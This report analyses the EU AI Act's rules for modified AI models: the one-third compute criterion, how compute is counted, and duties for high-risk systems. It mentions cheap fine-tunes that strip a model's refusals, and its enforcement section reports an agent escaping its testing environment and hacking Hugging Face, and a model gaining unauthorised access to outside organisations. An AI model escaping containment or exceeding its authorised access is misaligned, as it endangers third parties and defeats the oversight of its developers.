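# Capability triggers for modified AI models and who bears the obligations

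## How AI models are modified and why responsibility becomes unclear

A modified AI model is made by changing or combining the internal numbers of one or more existing models, called base models. The organisation that developed a base model and placed it on the market is the original provider, and any other organisation or person that changes it is a modifier. Most modifications are routine, such as a hospital adapting a general model to its clinical notes or a hobbyist shrinking one to fit on a laptop. But a modifier can also give a model abilities that the original provider never tested, or remove the refusals that the provider trained into it. Lawmakers who write duties for AI developers therefore have to decide when those duties apply to a modified model and who must perform them.

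### Weights and the cost of training them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with input text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To set the weights, a training program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode the model's knowledge and abilities, but in a form nobody can read directly. Anyone who changes the weights therefore has to run the model to find out what the change did.

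Providers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and at most sell customers a fine-tuning service, so they have some control over what customers change. Providers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. The standard approximation for language models is

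training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should move takes about four more. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and for those N is the number in use, not the total.

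Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a modifier trains the model further, making three passes over 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. D is then 150 million, and the run takes 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the original training compute. If one Nvidia H100 chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is fairly typical, the base model took about 500 chip-years to train and the modification takes less than two chip-days. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the original training cost $13 million and the modification costs roughly $130.

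### What modifiers do to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of data. The term covers both the choice of training signal and the choice of which weights to update. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats these choices separately.

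Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples, usually instructions paired with good responses. Continued pre-training keeps training the model to predict the next token in raw text, typically a large amount of it from one field or language. Doing this with 500 billion new tokens would take another 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model above, a thirtieth of its original training compute. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The modifier needs compute to generate each attempt (about 2N operations per token) as well as to train on it, and usually needs several attempts per problem.

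Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger "teacher", which makes it hard to account for the compute behind the student. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher generates a billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter student, generating the text takes 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP and training the student on it takes only 4.2 × 10^19. A regulator who counted only the student's training would include less than a quarter of this compute and none of the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

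Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this usually takes more than a terabyte of chip memory, because the training program stores several extra numbers for each weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and adding a small trainable correction to selected layers. For a layer with an 8,192 by 8,192 grid of weights, or 67 million in total, LoRA writes the correction as the product of two thin grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together these hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. LoRA mostly saves memory. The arithmetic falls only from about 6ND to about 4ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. A modifier can publish the correction, called an adapter, as a small separate file for users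 to attach to a base model they download elsewhere.

Other methods need little training or none. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models takes about as many operations as running one of them on a single token. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model of that size from 140 gigabytes to 35. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, for instance about pathogens, usually through more training.

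Pacchiardi and colleagues expect unlearning, pruning and quantisation to lower a model's performance in most cases. They also say that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. This is only partly reassuring, because a modifier can also remove a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests.

Many techniques change what a model can achieve without changing its weights. These include writing better prompts, drawing several answers and keeping the best, and giving the model tools such as a search engine or a place to run code. Another is scaffolding, which is software that breaks a task into steps and calls the model repeatedly. Pacchiardi and colleagues class these as changes to the surrounding system, not to the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a broader definition of a modifier, which includes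 someone who builds scaffolding around another developer's model. The broader definition suits anyone who cares mainly about what the finished product can do. The narrower one, which covers only changes to the weights, has the advantage of separating a new model from a new way of using an old one.

### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face, a US company, runs the largest public repository of models, and its *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960 in late October 2026. Not all of these are derivatives, and counts of derivatives vary by source. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Constellation Research quotes a passage that puts Hugging Face's count at 151,448 by August, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. The Chinese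 news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) that the count had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) published in August, was above 300,000. These figures differ more because of definitions than because of growth, and a law that attached duties to "derivatives" would face the same difficulty.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the most detailed study of how models descend from one another. It analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and identified 320,065 pairs of parent and child models with licence information. Its example of an ordinary model family is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest quantisations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants,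 but these extended the family to five generations. Merges, which have two or more parents, were considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative.

Information gets lost when one model is built from another. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's documentation page was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had pages containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence also changed in 15% of parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive to permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence terms with it, but when the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became one of two standard licences that contain no such terms.

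Few of these models are widely used. By the end of July 2026, 85.6% of the public models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of public models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Derivatives still account for a real share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributed 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to continued pre-training and 4% to quantisation. Models that had been through at least two rounds of modification accounted for 7%.

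Some popular derivatives are made to undo the original provider's safeguards. Four of the top thirty models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October 2026 had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, labels for models that someone has modified to try to remove refusals. One was a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, last updated about a day after DeepSeek's own copy.

### Compute triggers and capability triggers

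No regulator could examine three million models, so a law needs a way to pick out the few that deserve attention. One way is a compute trigger, a rule under which obligations begin when the computation used in training passes a set amount. The EU's AI Act, which contains a prominent compute trigger, regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. It presumes that such a model belongs to a more strictly regulated class, models with systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For modifications, the European Commission's guidelines add an indicative threshold of one third of the base model's training compute. In the worked example, a modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion further tokens to reach it.

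A capability trigger is a rule that imposes obligations once tests show that a model can do certain things, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. The AI Act also allows this approach, since the Commission can consider a model's benchmark results when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

Compute is a practical measure because a modifier can calculate it before starting and an auditor can check it against the chip rental bill. But nobody can tell from the figure what the training was for. A company that continues pre-training on a trillion tokens of Finnish text uses thousands of times more compute than one that fine-tunes away a model's refusals, and may well end up with the safer model. Quantisation and merging add almost nothing to the figure. Capability tests measure something much closer to what lawmakers worry about, but someone has to choose the tests,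 set the pass mark, pay for the testing and decide whether the model gets tools and scaffolding during them. The modifier also learns the result only once the modified model exists.

### Who owes the duties

Either trigger determines only whether the law regulates the modified model. A legislature can settle that clearly and still leave open who must test the model, document it and report its failures. For example, a small firm might fine-tune a regulated open-weight model for two chip-days and produce a model that can do something dangerous that the base model could not. A rule may well treat the new model as regulated because its base was. That would not settle whether the firm has become a provider, or whether the original provider must now answer for a model it has never seen.

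The case for holding the original provider responsible rests on its knowledge and money. The provider knows what went into the training data, usually has a safety team, and alone decided whether to release the weights. However, Williams and colleagues doubt that original providers can predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour, which would let providers build in a safety margin before release, and they are sceptical that one will arrive soon. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese ones, as 华尔街见闻 reported, so an American regulator who held the original provider responsible would often be dealing with a provider abroad.

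The modifier, by contrast, controls the change. It chose the data and the purpose, and it can decline to release the result. Yet it may know very little about the model it started from, and this gets worse with each generation because, as Laufer and colleagues measured, documentation shrinks. There can also be more than one modifier. According to a report quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face in August 2026 was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models. Someone who builds on an Unsloth version of Qwen has two predecessors, Unsloth and Qwen's developer, and only the developer trained the model. Placing the obligations on modifiers is also difficult because there are many of them, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and duties that a corporation would absorb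 could stop an individual altogether.

Duties can be divided between the original developer and the modifier so that each is responsible for what it did, which is also what it knows about. The AI Act leans towards this approach. Its Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification itself, which could mean, for example, adding information about the new training data to the existing documentation. This works well when the risk comes from one party, but less well when a base model has dangerous knowledge that it was trained not to reveal and a modifier removes only that refusal, since each party can then blame the other's contribution.

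Legislators may also choose not to put specific duties on either party. The ordinary law of negligence and product liability would still apply, and Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could clarify how it covers modifiers or publish voluntary guidance. This approach is attractive because most derivatives are hardly used, and it keeps regulation away from hobbyists. However, courts award damages only after harm has occurred, and a modifier working alone may be unable to pay them.

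## The EU's one-third rule for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Recital 97 mentions that people may modify or fine-tune these models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this makes the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide a working answer.

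The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A modifier who relies on a different reading may have to defend it in court.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission classifies models mainly by compute. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative. The rules don't cover a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job, but they can cover an unusually versatile model below the threshold. The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, reported that the research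 group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. The Act itself presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP on the basis that such models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

For modifications, the European Commission starts from a different test. A modifier becomes a provider only by making a significant change to how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission takes support from the Blue Guide, its manual on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. (Substantial modification, the Act's test for changes to high-risk AI systems, is separate and has its own definition.)

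Because modifiers need something they can check, the Commission adds the indicative one-third criterion:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the base model

Many developers do not publish their base model's training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP if the base model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The costs below assume, as before, $3 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip.

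| Training compute of the base model | Threshold if the modifier knows or can estimate that figure | Cost of reaching it | Threshold otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^22 | $140,000 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | $4.4 million | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP (systemic risk) | 4 × 10^24 | $8.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP (systemic risk) | 3.3 × 10^25 | $70 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |

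The fallback figures in effect treat every base model as the smallest in its class, so a modifier who doesn't know the base model's actual training compute usually faces a lower threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the second row, the threshold is lower by a factor of about 60. A developer who publishes parameter and training-token counts therefore lets modifiers use the higher threshold, because anyone can then estimate the compute.

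### Why the threshold depends on the base model

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification costs more on a larger model. Training on a given set of new data takes compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. The approximation for training compute makes the point precisely. If a base model has N parameters and D training tokens, and a modifier trains all of it on d new tokens, the criterion is

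6 × N × d > 1/3 × 6 × N × D

N cancels, leaving d > D/3. A modifier doing ordinary further training therefore becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did.

Under the one-third rule, the number of new training tokens needed to cross the line depends on how much data the original model was trained on, regardless of its size. The annex to the guidelines includes estimates for several small models. One has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, so a modifier would cross the line at 4 trillion new tokens. Another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which puts the line at 12 trillion. The Commission gives no reason to think that the smaller model needs three times as much new text before it changes significantly.

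The rule also allows the largest modifications to the models trained with the most compute, which are usually the most capable. Someone modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without meeting the criterion. That is more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk.

The European Commission chose one third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to use enough new data for the copyright duties to matter. If the base model had systemic risk, the Commission also expects the risk to change in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. The guidelines cite no experiments to support these expectations. The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities and that few modifications may currently meet the criterion,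 which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

Modifications that use little compute but significantly affect risk are a harder problem. Suppose someone removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk using a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, as in the earlier example of a two-chip-day fine-tune. This could well be a significant change in systemic risk, which is the underlying test, but it falls short of the one-third criterion by a factor of more than 30,000. The European Commission's guidelines spell out exceptions on both sides of the compute line for defining general-purpose models but not for modifications, although they do say that every case needs its own assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically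 when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines leave the Commission room to treat whoever removed the refusals as a provider, but a modifier who relied on the FAQ would conclude that it had no provider obligations.

### How the rule changed from the April draft

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set a much lower threshold. A modifier became a provider at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That was a third of the compute at which the draft presumed a model to be general-purpose, and it did not vary with the base model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists the one-third threshold as unchanged, but the compute figure to which the fraction applies did change.

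A modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model would have reached the draft threshold after about 7 billion tokens of further training, at a cost of roughly $6,000. The final threshold for the same model is 700 times higher. The draft threshold would have covered many ordinary commercial fine-tunes, including harmless ones, but not the $130 run that removes refusals.

The Commission also raised the compute threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It had based the lower figure partly on models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, then decided these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

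### What a modifier must do after becoming a provider

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build the model into products, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Under recital 109, as the European Commission applies it, a modifier needs to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data used for it.

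The original provider keeps its duties for the base model, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May point out in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that builds a product on the modified model may also owe the Act's duties for AI systems. These are separate from the duties for models, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*.

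Dividing the documentation this way works only if the base model already has some. Providers of many open-weight models do not have to produce any, and providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A modifier could therefore have to document its change to a model that has no documentation yet.

If the base model had systemic risk, a modifier that becomes the provider takes on the full systemic-risk duties, which are much heavier. It must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will, report its compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

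It is unclear how far recital 109 limits these extra duties. The European Commission states the limit for documentation, copyright and training summaries, but says only that the modifier "must comply" with the systemic-risk obligations. In practice, a modifier could hardly evaluate its change in isolation. If the base model has a dangerous capability but refuses to use it, and the modification removes that refusal, only a test of the modified model will show the danger.

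A modifier can still leave the systemic-risk class by showing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. It may submit evidence, such as benchmark results, with its notification. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission treats well-controlled risks as still present. The argument may become easier to make over time, because the comparison is with the most advanced models of the day and not with a fixed standard. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

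### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation, supply information to product builders or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate safety restrictions. Providers may sell optional support, but they lose the exemption if users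 can reach the model only through the provider's own site and have to pay or look at advertisements there.

The open-source exemption depends on how each provider releases its own model. A company that modifies an open-source model past the one-third threshold and sells access without publishing the modified weights does not qualify, even though the original model was open-source. If it publishes the weights under a qualifying licence and the model has no systemic risk, it still has to have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the data it added.

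The rules also apply only to models placed on the market, which means supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and that can include giving them away. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model with no commercial purpose may therefore fall outside the rules, however much compute they used. A company that uses its modified model only in-house may still be covered, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

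### Updates by the original provider and fine-tuning through an API

The one-third criterion applies only to modifiers. If the original provider trains its own model further, the result is legally the same model, however much compute the provider uses. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider, or someone acting for it, does to the model afterwards. It takes this view because developers constantly distil, quantise and merge versions of their own models, so nobody could reliably separate one model from the next.

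This also reverses the April draft, under which a provider's own changes above 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have produced a distinct model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The provider still has to keep the documentation current as it updates the model, reassess systemic risk throughout the lifecycle and track the running total of compute. If an update takes that total past 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to notify the Commission.

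It therefore matters who made a modification, and this is less clear when a model is fine-tuned through an API. The customer uploads training examples, the provider runs the training on its own servers, and the customer can use the tuned model but never receives the weights. In a footnote, the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment and that control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the original provider should count as the modifier, since it can inspect the training data, test the tuned model and switch it off. If so, the customer's version is part of the original model's lifecycle and the provider's duties extend to it. When someone downloads the weights and modifies the model themselves, they have all of that control. The footnote does not settle intermediate cases, such as a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model and tunes it on customers'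 instructions.

A company can also become a model's provider without modifying it. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

### What counts as training compute

The annex to the guidelines offers two ways to estimate compute. One is the approximation already used in this report, six operations per parameter per training token. The other multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, which is a wide margin for a rule about ratios. If a base model's estimated compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between 4.4 × 10^24 and 8.2 × 10^24, and a third of it between 1.5 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^24.

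The European Commission uses cumulative compute to decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. In principle, this includes all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Compute spent on | Included in cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Training weights that the model reuses, including those of its base model | Yes |
| Training the models that go into a merge | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
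| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent ("teacher") model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only taught the developers something | No |

A modified model's total thus includes all the compute of its base, and a merged model's total includes that of its components. Merging two independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one above 10^25 FLOP with almost no new computation. The total is less clear if the two models are fine-tunes of the same base. Counting a shared base of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP twice gives 1.26 × 10^25, while counting it once leaves the merged model well below 10^25. The annex does not address this case, but counting the base once makes more sense because it was trained only once.

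By contrast, none of the teacher's training compute counts toward a distilled student model's total, even if the student acquires much of the teacher's ability. The compute used to generate the student's training text may count. In the earlier example, a teacher used 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to generate a billion tokens, and the student used 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP to train on them. The student's cumulative compute includes both figures if the text is private, but only the second if the developer publishes it, even though the student is identical.

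For models without systemic risk, the annex defines training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Read literally, this excludes the generation of synthetic data, so the one-third criterion would measure a smaller quantity for these models. It is also unclear whether the definition covers the attempts that a model generates in reinforcement learning. The annex does not mention them by name, and a modifier close to the threshold could argue either way. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so including the attempts raises the total by about a third if the modifier trains on all of them, and by more if it discards most of them.

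### Passing 10^25 FLOP without a new provider

A base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls just under the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If a modifier trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of about $4 million, the modification uses 22% of the base model's compute, below the one-third threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But the modified model's total includes the base model's compute, so it reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the level for presumed systemic risk.

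On the one-third criterion alone, this model has no provider. The modifier used too little compute to become one, and the original provider remains responsible for a base model that is still at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The duty to notify the Commission falls on providers, so nobody would have to notify it. The original provider would have had to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties if it had done the same training itself, and so would the modifier if it had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

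The same gap exists for any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third of its compute brings the total above 10^25. The European Commission expressly addresses modifications of models that already have systemic risk, but not modifications that move a model into that class.

The modifier is probably a provider under the Act. The Act itself sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, while the one-third criterion is only an indication in non-binding guidelines. Moving a model from the ordinary category to presumed systemic risk also looks like a significant change in systemic risk. However, the presumption determines which models pose systemic risk, not who provides them, and the FAQ gives modifiers below the one-third threshold good reason to think they are not providers.

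Oddly, a modifier that could neither find nor estimate the base model's compute would get a clearer answer. Its threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it would have used 60 times that much. It would therefore be a provider, but it could not calculate that its model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP passes through three unconnected companies, each of which trains it with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Each modification is 30% of the base model's compute, so none meets the criterion. Together they add 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 90%, and a company that did all of this training in a single run would be a provider.

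| Model | Total compute | A third of the base model | A third of the immediate predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 × 10^24 | | |
| After the first modifier | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| After the second | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| After the third | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The criterion refers to the compute of "the original model", which for the second and third companies could mean either the base model or the version they received. The last two columns show both readings. If the third company had used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be a provider on the first reading but not on the second. The second reading also lets the allowance grow along the chain. Each modifier could multiply the total compute by almost 4/3, so three modifiers could more than double the original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

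The guidelines contain no rule for adding up modifications by different companies, or by one company that divides its training into several runs. Combining one company's runs seems easy to justify, since a company could otherwise avoid the criterion by stopping and restarting. Combining different companies' modifications is harder to justify, because the last company to modify the model would become responsible due to training it neither did nor controlled. The underlying test of significant change does not obviously help, because if each modification is modest, no single company has changed the model significantly, although the final version may differ greatly from the base.

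None of the three companies is a provider, so none has to document its modification. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation tends to shrink with each generation of models on Hugging Face. If the third company measures its modification against the version it received, it may have no way to estimate the compute used to make that version. It would then use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would make it a provider.

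### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes, order a recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling an open-weight model would have limited effect, since it would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

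The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models to report problems. More than 30 providers received requests, TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned safety and others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly those sent to companies that had not published training summaries.

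The most prominent cases involve original providers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. In September a Commission spokesman had said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more details, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

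Checking modifiers as well would take staff the AI Office may not have. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including claims about compute. A modifier below the one-third line makes no declaration, so if it undercounted its compute, the AI Office would have to learn of the modification from someone else.

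There is no public sign that the Commission has treated a modifier as the provider of a modified model. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates the formal adoption of the guidelines to November 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have revised them since. It had not requested technical standards on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. A modifier that becomes a provider can instead show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

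The Act lets the Commission use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to change the thresholds and add benchmarks for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities, which could reduce its reliance on compute. The Commission does not appear to have done so. Until it does, only compute automatically triggers a provider's duty to notify the Commission, either because the model's total compute passes 10^25 FLOP or because a modification of a model with systemic risk meets the one-third criterion.

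## The EU's separate test for high-risk AI systems

The one-third rule covers AI models. The AI Act has a different modification rule for AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models, and that rule does not depend on compute. A recruiting system, for example, might combine a language model with instructions for judging applications, a scoring formula and a screen where recruiters see the results, and a change to any of these parts can matter under this rule.

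The rule applies to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by what they are for. Some are medical devices or other regulated products, or safety components of them. The rest serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and robust. Before release, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of recruiting systems do this assessment themselves, without an outside body.

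### What counts as a substantial modification

Substantial modification is the Act's term for a change that requires a new assessment. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change has to meet three conditions:

- it happens after the system has gone on the market or into use;
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment; and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

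The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as it appears in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

It is unclear how much a change has to affect compliance. The definition uses the word "affected" rather than "reduced", so an update that makes a system more accurate might count. Recital 128 of the AI Act supports an even wider reading, under which a system becomes new after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a different operating system. The Blue Guide, the EU's product-law manual, sets a narrower test. Schnurr summarises it as a rule of thumb in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe). A modification is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures. Under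 this test, an update that only improves the system would not count.

After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment even if only the existing customer continues to use it. The Blue Guide does not require anyone to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect, which should keep the cost of small changes down.

### Three ways to become the provider

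The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways a distributor, importer, customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

| Route | What the company does | Status of the system beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25(1)(a) | Puts its own name or trademark on the system | High-risk | A staffing agency sells a vendor's screening tool under its own brand |
| 25(1)(b) | Makes a substantial modification, after which the system is still high-risk | High-risk | A retailer adds video analysis to a screening tool |
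| 25(1)(c) | Changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk | Not high-risk | A company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs |

A company that only rebrands a system can agree by contract that the vendor keeps the duties. The Act has no such wording for the other two routes. The new provider takes on all the provider duties for the system, whereas recital 109 lets anyone who modifies a model limit their documentation to the change.

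### What the original provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the company that first released the system is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the AI Act, spells out this duty. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The amendments also allow fines for companies that refuse.

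A company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. That wording only fits systems that are not already high-risk, so the developer of a general chatbot could use the exemption but the vendor of a recruiting system probably could not. The exemption is also clumsily drafted, because taken literally it means that none of Article 25(2) applies, including the sentence that releases the original provider. Its closing words suggest that it should remove only the duty to help.

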